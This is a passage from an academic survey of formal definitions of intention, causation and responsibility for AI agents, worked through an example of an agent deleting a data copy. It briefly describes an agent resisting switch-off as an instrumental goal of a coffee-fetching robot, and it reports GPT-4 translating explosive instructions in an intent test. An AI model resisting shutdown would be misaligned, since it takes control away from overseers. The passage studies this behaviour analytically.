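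Other logics do not allow accidental actions. *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues) covers only intentional actions and requires that any action an agent performs is one it also performs in every world compatible with its goals. So if running over the pedestrian is one of Louis's actions, he intended it. The modeller can avoid this conclusion only by describing the collision as an effect of his driving.

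Broersen's levels also classify Louis's case correctly. He does not know that he is killing his uncle, so he does not do it knowingly, and therefore not intentionally. But requiring knowledge seems too strict, because a poisoner may be unsure whether the dose is large enough and still kill his victim intentionally. Replacing knowledge with belief does not help if the poisoner has no settled belief either way.

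### Leaving out present-directed intentions

Singh avoids some of these problems by using "intention" only for future-directed intentions. He considers these more useful because they connect an agent's strategy with its behaviour and help others predict it. *Conflicting intentions*, which uses a stit model, also deals only with future-directed intentions.

According to Singh, philosophers use present-directed intentions mainly to decide whether behaviour is an action. In one of their examples, a man intends to move his arm, but it moves because a neurosurgeon has sent a pulse through an electrode. Singh thinks such puzzles have limited value for computer science. To determine whether an agent intended an action, he suggests asking whether the agent performed it as part of an earlier intention. This test leaves out spur-of-the-moment actions, such as catching a falling glass.

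Singh distinguishes intending something from doing it intentionally. Someone who intends to load paper into a photocopier may intentionally pick up a particular ream without having intended in advance to use that one. In Singh's approach, agents intentionally bring about whatever results from following their strategies, even by chance. This gives the right result for the ream of paper, but it also implies that Louis intentionally ran over his uncle and that A intentionally brought about the loss of the data on h₄, since both were following their strategies.

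The neurosurgeon case also has a counterpart in software. Suppose A plans to delete the live copy at midnight, but an intruder using A's credentials sends the same command a second earlier. The copy disappears almost exactly when A planned, through the command A planned to use. Singh's model starts with actions already assigned to agents, so before building the model, an investigator would have to decide whether A deleted the copy.

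## The intention with which a choice was made

Singh's test checks for an earlier plan, so it cannot explain a choice made without one. Another approach is to examine the choice itself. When A deleted the live copy, it could have archived the data or waited instead, so deleting must have had some advantage for A. To identify that advantage, we take a possible one, imagine that another action would also have provided it, and ask whether A would still have had a reason to delete.

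In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who waters her plants. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar definition six years earlier. Both definitions compare expected utilities in situations that did not occur. Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot make this comparison because it has neither utilities nor a way to express what would have happened otherwise.

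### Causal influence models

A structural causal influence model sorts the variables of a causal model into three kinds. A decision variable represents what the agent does, utility variables represent how much the agent values the result, and chance variables represent everything else. The equations for the chance and utility variables can also include background conditions from outside the model. Ward and colleagues call a complete assignment of these conditions a setting.

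The deletion example has two settings, one with the backup on (probability 0.9) and one with it off (probability 0.1). We can model it as follows:

| Variable | Kind | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | decision | A's policy |
| Backup | chance | background conditions |
| Live copy | chance | action |
| Archiving cost | chance | action |
| Disk space | chance | live copy |
| Data | chance | live copy, backup |
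| Value to A | utility | disk space, archiving cost |

In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before acting. A's decision has no incoming arrows, because A cannot see the backup setting. A policy is a rule that selects an action given what the agent observes. Since A observes nothing before acting, its policy is one of its three actions.

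An intervention replaces the function for one variable and leaves the other functions unchanged, so the only other variables it can affect are those downstream in the causal graph. Fixing the live copy as erased frees the disk space, but fixing the disk space as free does not erase the live copy.

The same kind of model can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Definitions of intention normally use the agent's beliefs, as in the case of Louis and his uncle.

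### What deleting was for

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intended actions separately from intended results. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and no alternative had higher expected utility. A's deletion meets this definition because deleting is worth 10, archiving 8 and waiting 0. If A had mistakenly chosen to archive the data, the archiving would not count as intended, even if A had planned it all day, because deleting was worth more.

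For results, the definition compares the action with a reference set, which contains some or all of the agent's alternatives. Let O be a set of variables. An agent intends to affect O by doing an action a if O is part of a set O′ that meets two conditions:

- Some alternative in the reference set would have been at least as good as a if the variables in O′ had taken the values that a gives them.
- No smaller set contained in O′ has this property.

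In other words, once the agent has what it wants from O′, it no longer needs to do a. The table applies this to the deletion, which is worth 10. Each row fixes one variable at the value it has if A deletes and shows what the alternatives would then be worth.

| Fixed as if A had deleted | Waiting | Archiving |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 8 |
| disk space | 10 | 8 |
| live copy | 10 | 8 |
| archiving cost | 0 | 10 |
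| data | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the reference set contains only waiting. Fixing the disk space raises the value of waiting to 10, so A intends to free the space. Fixing the live copy as erased has the same effect, because the erasure frees the space, so A also intends to remove the live copy as a means of freeing the space. Fixing the data does not change the value of waiting, so A does not intend to lose the data.

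The second condition, minimality, excludes the data from what was intended. If we fixed the data and the disk space together, waiting would be worth 10, but fixing the disk space alone would have been enough. Without minimality, every side effect would count as intended once we combined it with a real aim.

The definition uses sets of variables because an agent may have several reasons for a choice, and removing any one of them may not change it. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an heir plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch, and values each death at 50. If one victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither. Fixing both deaths removes his reason to plant the bomb, and fixing only one does not, so under the definition he intends both.

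The data row doesn't depend on the probability that the backup is off. It would be the same if the backup had been off all week and A knew it. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the modeller decides whether A intends a loss it foresees with certainty. Here the verdict follows from A's utilities and the causal structure. A would have had the same reason to delete if the data would have disappeared anyway.

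### Compared with what?

If the reference set contains only archiving, the result changes. Fixing the disk space or the live copy makes no difference, because archiving also frees the space and still has a cost of 2. Only fixing the archiving cost at zero raises the value of archiving to 10, so on this comparison A intends to avoid the cost of 2.

With both alternatives in the reference set, A intends to free the space, to remove the live copy and to avoid the cost. Kleiman-Weiner and others always included every alternative in an earlier version of the theory, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a counterexample to that approach. In the counterexample, Daniel, a philanthropist, gets one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports.

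| Daniel's options | Schools | Clinics | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He chooses programme 1, and since he cares equally about schools and clinics, he presumably intends to support both. But if the five schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch to it. Guaranteeing the schools alone is enough to change his choice, so by minimality he does not intend to support the clinics. If we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing, we have to guarantee both the schools and the clinics before he would give it up, so he intends to support both.

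Doing nothing is often a natural comparison, but using it as the only one can miss a motive. In another example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose a pair of new shoes, or do nothing. It values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1 for overhead. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so it saves George. Compared with doing nothing, it intends only to save George. Its intention to spare its shoes shows up only when the comparison also includes saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the reference set may include both the default and what society regards as the moral choice.

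Archiving has a similar role in the deletion example. The owner of the data will probably ask why A erased the copy when it could have moved it, not why A acted rather than leaving the disk full. The answer is that A was avoiding a cost of 2. "To free the space" and "to avoid the cost" are both correct, but they answer different questions. This makes the dependence on a reference set less worrying, provided that anyone who reports an intention also reports the comparison behind it. It remains a problem for a tribunal that needs a single answer, since each side could pick the comparison that suits it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

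Ties cause a further difficulty. Suppose archiving carried no penalty, so that archiving and deleting were both worth 10. If the reference set included archiving, archiving would be as good as deleting even with no variables fixed, so minimality would exclude every variable. A would then intend nothing by deleting. That may be a fair answer to why A deleted rather than archived, but A was still trying to free the space.

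### Compared in which model?

The verdict also depends on how the modeller divides the situation into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where one person is standing. The side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley stops only because it hits that person.

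If a model has one variable for the collision and another for the death, the agent who pulls the lever intends to hit the person but not to kill him. If the trolley were certain to hit him anyway, the agent would not need to pull the lever, because the collision would stop the trolley. If he were certain to die but the trolley were not going to hit him, the agent would still need to pull it. But a model with a single variable for both implies that the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think such a model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him.

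The same question arises when a disk has no backup, so that erasing the live copy always destroys the data. A intends only the erasure if the modeller keeps "live copy erased" and "data lost" as separate variables, but intends to destroy the data if the modeller merges them. An agent that deletes someone's only copy could therefore be judged not to have intended the loss just because the model separates the two variables, and the definition doesn't determine whether that separation is fair.

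Whether A intends the erasure also depends on the model's arrows. In the model above, the archiving cost depends on the action. Suppose instead that it is a charge for storing the moved copy, and so depends on the live copy. Fixing the live copy as erased would then remove the charge and make archiving worth 10, so A would intend the erasure even when archiving is the only alternative considered.

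The definition can also miss an aim. A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and studying at −1. Guaranteeing good grades would be enough to stop her studying, because the job would follow. Guaranteeing only the job would not, because she would still study for the grades. By minimality, she does not intend to get the job, although she wants it as much as the grades. Adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring her restores the expected verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend using different variables for means and ends, but a modeller who adds variables until the verdict looks right is relying on a prior judgement of what the student intended.

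### Intending a particular outcome

So far the definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to have. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the definition should also capture that she intends the patient to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a value if it intends to affect the variable and the value is the best of those it considers possible, given its action. They admit that this sounds odd when the result is uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but we would hardly say they intend to.

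Ward and colleagues find two more serious faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An agent may count as intending an outcome that it cannot influence, and as not intending the outcome for which it acted. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm the most utility, though it cannot make this happen. Because this is the best possible outcome, the definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake.

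Ward and colleagues' own definition applies to outcomes in particular settings. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome in a setting e if the outcome is part of a set of outcomes Y, each with its own set of settings, that meets three conditions:

- The settings for the outcome in question include e.
- Some policy in the reference set would be at least as good as π if each outcome in Y were guaranteed, in its settings, to be what π makes it.
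- No smaller choice of outcomes or settings would be enough.

The restriction to settings matters for agents that adapt to circumstances. In another of their examples, a spy wants enemy submarines to enter a minefield and signals "east" or "west" according to where the mines are. The spy intentionally sends a submarine east in settings where the mines are to the east. If the signal fails to arrive and the submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy does not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened without the signal. Guaranteeing the result in that setting would change nothing, so the minimality requirement excludes the setting.

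In the deletion example, this definition agrees with the previous one. Compared with waiting, A intentionally frees the space and removes the live copy on both h₃ and h₄, but does not intentionally lose the data.

Minimal sets of settings can also give strange results. Suppose A's goals do include the data, and losing it would reduce the value by 15. Deleting is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 8.5, which is still better than archiving. If free space were guaranteed only when the backup was on, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. That already exceeds 8.5, so minimality removes the setting in which the backup is off. On h₄, A would then free the space but not intentionally, although it acts for the same reason as on h₃ and cannot tell the two apart.

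### Causes, paths and side effects

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is always an actual cause, in the agent's own model, of whatever the agent intentionally causes. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if three conditions hold:

- Both events happened.
- If the first had been different, the second would not have happened, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.
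- The first event contains nothing superfluous.

The clause about other variables is needed for cases with a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy would have thrown. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

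The converse of the theorem fails. On h₄, A's deletion is an actual cause of the loss, since the data would have survived if A had waited, but A did not intend the loss.

An intentional result requires more than actual causation. Suppose A knows that a clean-up script will free the space at midnight if A does nothing. A's deletion would still be an actual cause of the free space, just as Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking. But Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under all its policies. This seems right, because an agent that knew about the script would not need to delete anything to free the space.

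The diagram alone can rule out some intentions, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the deletion example, arrows lead from the action to the live copy, then to the disk space, and then to the value. Another arrow leads from the live copy to the data, but none leads from the data to the value, so A cannot intend the loss of the data in this model, whatever numbers it uses.

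For any diagram with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the outcome intended, but the path alone does not prove intention. Ward and colleagues note that the same condition identifies instrumental control incentives, which formalize the instrumental goals that AI safety researchers study. In their example, a robot fetching coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives, and by the definition it intends each of these steps.

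The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not, by this definition, intend the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues use Hal Ashton's list of requirements for a legal definition of algorithmic intent, but Ashton wants such nearly certain side effects to count as indirectly intended. A court could cover these side effects with a separate test of foresight.

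### Inferring intention from behaviour

An investigator can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition. Instead of comparing utilities, the investigator observes whether the system acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed. If it does, the system behaviourally intends that outcome. The minimality conditions stay the same.

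To apply this to A, we would first arrange for the disk to have free space at midnight whatever A did, and see whether A still deleted the copy. We would then repeat the test, this time arranging for the data to be lost whatever A did. If A deleted the copy only in the second case, it behaviourally intended to free the space but not to lose the data.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree under two assumptions:

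- The system is robustly optimal, which means that it chooses the best policy under every intervention.
- It departs from the reference policy only for a strictly higher utility.

A's case shows why both are needed. If nobody told A about the free space and A could not detect it, A would go on deleting, and we would wrongly conclude that it did not care about space. Even if A knew, deleting and waiting would both be worth 10, so an A that broke ties in favour of deleting would also fail the test, even though its purpose had been to free the space.

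Without these assumptions, the behavioural definition applies very widely. A thermostat stops heating once something else guarantees that the room is warm, so it behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intent to anything that adapts, and consider it more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent. Whether a system that passes the test has an intention is a separate question.

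### Coins, ambulances and bananas

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier results on CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. Lauro Langosco and others had found that an agent trained on such levels kept running right even when they placed the coin directly in front of it. Since guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. They conclude that an agent trained with coins in many places had intended to get it, because that agent did change course. They could not check every combination of outcomes, so for the first agent the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

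They also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by stating in the prompt that the outcome was guaranteed. If the meaning of the reply changed, they counted that as a change of policy.

In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

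In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. They then added a rule that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to the fruit once the user had said "monkey". By the definition, it intended to elicit "monkey" as a means of eliciting "banana".

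The test gave the wrong result on a request for translation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

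Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions as a recipe for C-4 until the prompt named it, just as the nephew did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, they say, it may have intended to instruct the user after all.

In both explanations, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave GPT-4 new information or changed what it was aiming at. The same doubt applies to the ambulance test, since a model could recommend aspirin once help is coming simply because that is the usual advice. The "banana" test is more convincing because it includes a control, in which mentioning an apple changed the prompt in much the same way but did not stop the hints. However, the published demonstrations are single conversations, with no count of how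 often the replies changed, and they are evidence only about GPT-4, not the models that have since replaced it.

### Measuring how closely behaviour fits an aim

Most systems are not robustly optimal. *Towards Responsible AI* lists three reasons an agent might pursue an aim imperfectly: its training ended too early, it was balancing several goals, or its model of the environment was slightly wrong. A graded measure can allow for such imperfections.

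Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed such a measure for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. Given an event such as a collision, they calculate three probabilities for each state:

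- P_max, the highest probability of the event that any policy could achieve
- P_min, the lowest
- P_π, the probability under the agent's actual policy

From these they define two quantities:

- Scope of agency = P_max − P_min
- Intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could matter. The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 if it makes it as unlikely as it can. For a sequence of states, the scope of agency is the average over the states, and the quotient is a weighted average in which states with more agency count for more.

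In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulate a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The model has about 120,000 states. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of the opposite, provided the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The thesis describes these thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices".

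In the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency only 0.18, which is too little for a verdict. On such a road, the car could do little to cause or prevent the collision. They therefore generated variations in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian more or less cautious, and the truck sometimes absent. They continued until they had enough evidence or reached 100 sequences, and compared three drivers:

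| Driver | Sequences used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intentional |

The researchers designed all three drivers by hand, so the results show that the measure can recover known designs in one simulated street. The thesis leaves a fuller validation, which would compare the measure's verdicts with people's judgements, to other work. The thesis interprets quotients in the middle range, like that of the second driver, as a sign of recklessness or negligence.

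The measure ignores the agent's beliefs. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. In slow zones, its driving would count as evidence of intentional speeding, although it was trying to keep to the limit. The thesis accepts this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That danger may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer to account, but it does not show that the car's purpose was to speed.

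A side effect can also count as intended. When A acts, the probability of losing the data is 0.1 if A deletes and 0 otherwise. The quotient for losing the data is therefore 1, the highest possible, and only the low scope of agency (0.1) keeps the loss from counting as intended. If the model includes the fact that the backup is off, the scope of agency is also 1, and the evidence that A intended the loss is as strong as it can be. Broersen's definition of an attempt had the same weakness. Both causal definitions conclude that A did not intend the loss.

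The variations might correct this, depending on what the investigator varies. If every sequence has a full disk, A deletes the copy each time and the quotient stays at 1. In sequences where the disk already has room, an A that wanted only space would leave the copy alone, giving a quotient of 0, while an A that wanted to destroy the data would still delete it. But to think of varying the disk space, the investigator would already need to suspect that A wanted space.

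## Responsibility for what was done, known and meant

Even a reliable test of what A intended would not settle whether A is to blame for the loss. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) combines intention with agency, knowledge and obligation in one stit logic and defines several kinds of responsibility as formulas.

The definitions are based on Broersen's categories of causal, informational and motivational responsibility, which match his levels of doing something objectively, knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form, for what the agent contributed, and a passive form, for what it failed to prevent.

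### Six formulas

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [A]φ ∧ ◇[A]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[A]¬φ |
| Informational | K[A]φ ∧ ◇K[A]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[A]¬φ ∧ ◇K[A]¬φ |
| Motivational | K[A]φ ∧ I[A]φ ∧ ◇K[A]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[A]¬φ ∧ I¬[A]¬φ ∧ ◇K[A]¬φ |

The expression ¬[A]¬φ means that A's choice does not rule φ out. Each formula ends with a clause stating that A could have prevented φ. For causal responsibility, it is enough that one of A's choices would have guaranteed ¬φ. For the other categories, A must have been able to prevent φ knowingly.

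In this logic, Iφ means that A has a present-directed intention that φ. Unlike Broersen's I[A]φ, it does not imply that A succeeds. The model represents A's intentions as sets of possibilities that A cannot rule out before choosing. Any two of these sets overlap, so A's intentions are consistent with each other. Iφ is true if φ is true in every possibility in at least one of the sets.

Ramírez Abarca notes two kinds of entailment:

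- Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. This holds because whatever A knows is true, and because A could have prevented anything it could have prevented knowingly.
- Active responsibility implies passive responsibility in the same category. If A guaranteed φ, then φ is true and A's choice did not rule it out.

The converses fail, so passive causal responsibility is the weakest of the six and active motivational responsibility the strongest.

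### Who is responsible for the loss

On h₄, neither A's choice nor B's guarantees the loss, so neither agent is actively responsible for it. Both are passively responsible, because each could have guaranteed that the data was safe.

A's passive responsibility is informational as well as causal, because A knows that deleting leaves the data's safety up to B and could knowingly have protected the data by archiving. B's passive responsibility is also both informational and causal if B knows that A might delete.

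Now suppose the backup is already off when A acts, but A cannot tell. Deleting then guarantees the loss, and A could have archived, so A is causally responsible in both forms. But A is not informationally responsible in either form, because as far as A knows, the backup may be on, in which case the data is safe even if A deletes. A therefore does not know that it is bringing about the loss, or even that it is failing to prevent it.

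| A's responsibility for the loss | Active causal | Passive causal | Active informational | Passive informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is choosing at the same moment | no | yes | no | yes |
| Backup already off, A cannot tell | yes | yes | no | no |
| Backup already off, A knows | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The top two rows differ only in when B acted, yet A is informationally responsible only in the top row. This is hard to justify as a judgment about A's state of mind.

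In the bottom row, whether A is also motivationally responsible depends on how specific its intention is. If A intends only that the space be free, it does not intend the loss, because archiving would carry out this intention without losing the data. But if A has settled on erasing the live copy, the data is lost in every possibility that fits its intention, so A intends the loss. Agents in this logic therefore intend every consequence they are certain their chosen means will have. Broersen's levels allow A to destroy the data knowingly but not intentionally, which this logic rules out once A has decided to free the space by erasing the copy.

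### From responsibility to blame

People can be responsible for things that nobody minds, such as a footprint on a busy road. Ramírez Abarca therefore adds obligations, which determine whether responsibility brings praise or blame. The model gives each history a value that reflects the relevant norms and need not match the agent's own utility. One choice is better than another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better.

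An agent A objectively ought to see to it that φ if every optimal choice guarantees φ. Subjective obligation accounts for A's ignorance because it depends on how A's choices compare across all the moments that A cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Objective and subjective obligations can differ, as in a well-known puzzle about a mine. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and leaving both open saves nine. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They have an objective obligation to block the miners' shaft, but no subjective obligation to block either shaft or to leave both open, because no choice is at least as good as the others in both possible situations. Many people would say, however, that the rescuers should leave both open.

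Ramírez Abarca ranks the combinations of obligations from most to least compelling:

| Objective obligation | Subjective obligation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stopping the car at a school crossing |
| no | yes | forfeiting a bet on a hidden coin when forfeiting pays as much as guessing correctly |
| yes | no | blocking a shaft in the mine |
| no | no | leaving a footprint |

Subjective obligations rank higher because agents always know that they have them and can always fulfil them knowingly. This is one version of the principle that ought implies can. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) studies several versions of it.

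Within each combination, blame for violating the obligation is low if the agent is only causally responsible, higher if it is also informationally responsible, and highest if it is motivationally responsible too. Active responsibility brings slightly more blame than passive responsibility in the same categories.

Suppose the norms give a history the value 1 if the data is safe and 0 if it is lost. Archiving and waiting are then better than deleting, so A objectively and subjectively ought to keep the data safe. If the backup was already off and A could not tell, A has the low active grade of blame. If B was choosing at the same moment, A has at least the middle passive grade. Ramírez Abarca gives no rule for comparing a lower active grade with a higher passive one, so the theory does not determine in which case A is more to blame.

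The obligations also depend heavily on small differences in value. Suppose the norms value histories as A does, with 10 for deleting and 8 for archiving, but subtract L if the data is lost. If L is more than 2, deleting is better than archiving when the backup is on and worse when it is off, so neither choice is better overall. Because of deleting's 2-point advantage when the backup is on, A has no obligation of either kind on h₄ to keep the data safe and deserves no blame, however large L is.

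*A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) includes another kind of obligation, which requires the choice with the highest expected value given the agent's own probabilities. By this standard A ought to archive once L exceeds 20, which seems much more reasonable.

### Two gamblers and three drivers

The grades of blame give surprising results in one of Ramírez Abarca's examples. Nikolai and Dolokhov each place a coin on a table without consulting the other. They win ten roubles if the coins match. Nikolai can also forfeit, which pays the same ten roubles, or leave, which pays nothing.

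In one version, Nikolai intends to win by matching coins because he thinks forfeiting is cowardly, and they lose. He intentionally chose an option that does not guarantee a win, so he is motivationally responsible for the loss, which is the highest grade of passive responsibility. In the other version, he intends to forfeit, but someone forces him to leave. He has only the middle grade of active responsibility, because he knowingly ensures that they win nothing but does not intend to.

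Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that some people would blame Nikolai more in the second version and leaves the comparison open. But the first verdict is strange even without the comparison, since Nikolai was trying to win. The formula I¬[A]¬φ requires only that he intended not to rule out losing, which is true of anyone who deliberately gambles. The formula also holds for A on h₄ if A has settled on deleting, whether or not A cares about the data.

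The example of the school crossing has three versions:

- A driver knowingly and intentionally drives on through the crossing.
- A gunman in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family unless the driver keeps going.
- A saboteur has switched the functions of the brake and the accelerator, so the car speeds up when the driver tries to stop.

Ramírez Abarca assigns these drivers high, middle and low blame, respectively. The order is plausible, but his explanation for the middle case is doubtful. He holds that the driver deserves less blame because he did not intend to drive on. Yet driving on is the driver's means of saving his family, so by Bratman's standards he does intend it. The threat seems to reduce his blame by giving him a strong reason to drive on, and Ramírez Abarca's theory does not represent such an excuse separately.

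### Grades of criminal intent

Most legal systems require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, for an act to be unlawful. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) formalises several grades of it by giving each a different type of obligation. For example, A violates an obligation not to destroy the data by destroying it, but violates an obligation not to knowingly destroy it only if A knows that it is doing so.

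Ramírez Abarca proposes conditions for five grades from American criminal law. The table applies them to the deletion, where "the duty" means an objective or subjective obligation to keep the data safe.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | A knows of the duty beforehand, and knowingly and intentionally sees to the loss |
| Knowing | A knows of the duty beforehand and knowingly sees to the loss |
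| Reckless | A believes it has the duty, erases the copy, which in fact ensures the loss, and believes that erasing might have this result |
| Negligent | A erases the copy, and a reasonable agent would have known of the duty and that erasing ensures the loss |
| Strict liability | A has the duty, sees to the loss and could have prevented it |

The condition for the purposeful grade is stricter than the legal description that Ramírez Abarca cites, which requires the actor to believe and hope that the relevant circumstances exist. Suppose A wants to destroy the data, thinks that the backup is probably off, and deletes. If the backup is off, A has done what it hoped to do. But A did not know that the data would be lost, so it is neither purposeful nor motivationally responsible. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's earlier version has a separate grade for agents that bring something about intentionally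 but not knowingly. The later formulas omit this grade because motivational responsibility in them requires knowledge.

### Running a known risk

The original A could plausibly be called reckless, because it knows there is a one in ten chance of destroying the data and deletes anyway to save a cost of 2. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) quotes a legal definition under which a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The six formulas cannot express recklessness in this sense. If the backup is already off, A's awareness of the risk does not make it informationally responsible. If B is still choosing, A is informationally responsible, but it would be equally responsible if the risk were one in a million.

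Ramírez Abarca therefore adds a belief operator, B, for the reckless grade, where B means that the agent assigns probability 1. The proposed formula includes this clause:

B◇([A]erased → lost)

The clause should mean that A believes erasing the copy might cause a loss. However, it uses a conditional that is true whenever its first part is false. The conditional is therefore true on any history where A archives the data, because A does not erase the copy there. Any agent that knows it could archive thus satisfies the clause, even if it is certain that the backup is on. If it is wrong about the backup, the formula counts it as reckless, although it was unaware of any risk.

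One could replace the clause with ¬B¬lost, which means A is not certain that the data will be safe. This correctly separates an agent that is aware of the risk from one that is mistakenly certain there is none. But it does not distinguish a tiny risk from a large one or represent whether the risk was justified.

Another limitation is that, under the formula, A is reckless only if erasing the copy ensured the loss. If B switches the backup off at the same moment, A's choice does not ensure the loss, so A does not qualify as reckless on h₄.

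The negligent grade depends on what the reasonable agent is assumed to know, which the formula does not specify. If the reasonable agent has only A's information, it would not have known that the backup was off, so A was not negligent. If the reasonable agent would have checked the setting before deleting, it would have known, so A was negligent as long as A had a way to check.

A legal test of recklessness needs a standard for how much risk is too much. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* points out that this makes it harder to prevent an algorithm from being reckless than to prevent it from intending harm. The programmer needs an external benchmark, which may change, and a ranking of possible outcomes by seriousness.

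*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) uses a reliability threshold as such a standard for companies. A company is reckless if it relies on a system despite clear evidence that the system's reliability is far below the required level. One example is a carmaker that uses a perception model in snow, knowing that the model was certified only on sunny-weather data and made many errors in simulated winter conditions. To apply this standard to A, someone would have to decide whether a 0.9 chance of keeping the data safe was good enough.

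### When the agent could not have done otherwise

All six formulas require that the agent could have prevented the outcome. Ramírez Abarca bases this requirement on the principle of alternate possibilities, under which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt (1969) proposed a counterexample in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself. As *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) describes the case, Black waits until Jones is about to decide and intervenes only if it is clear that Jones will decide against the action. Jones decides to perform it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided acting as he did, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

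The deletion example gives a similar case. Suppose the backup is off and Black has installed a script that will erase the live copy if A is about to do anything but delete. A does not know about the script, wants to destroy the data, and deletes. The script never runs, but the data is lost on every history, so A could not have prevented the loss and all six formulas are false.

One reply is that Jones still had a small alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* reports Frankfurt's answer that such a "flicker" is not a morally significant action. At most it comes before a decision, and people are responsible for what they decide and do.

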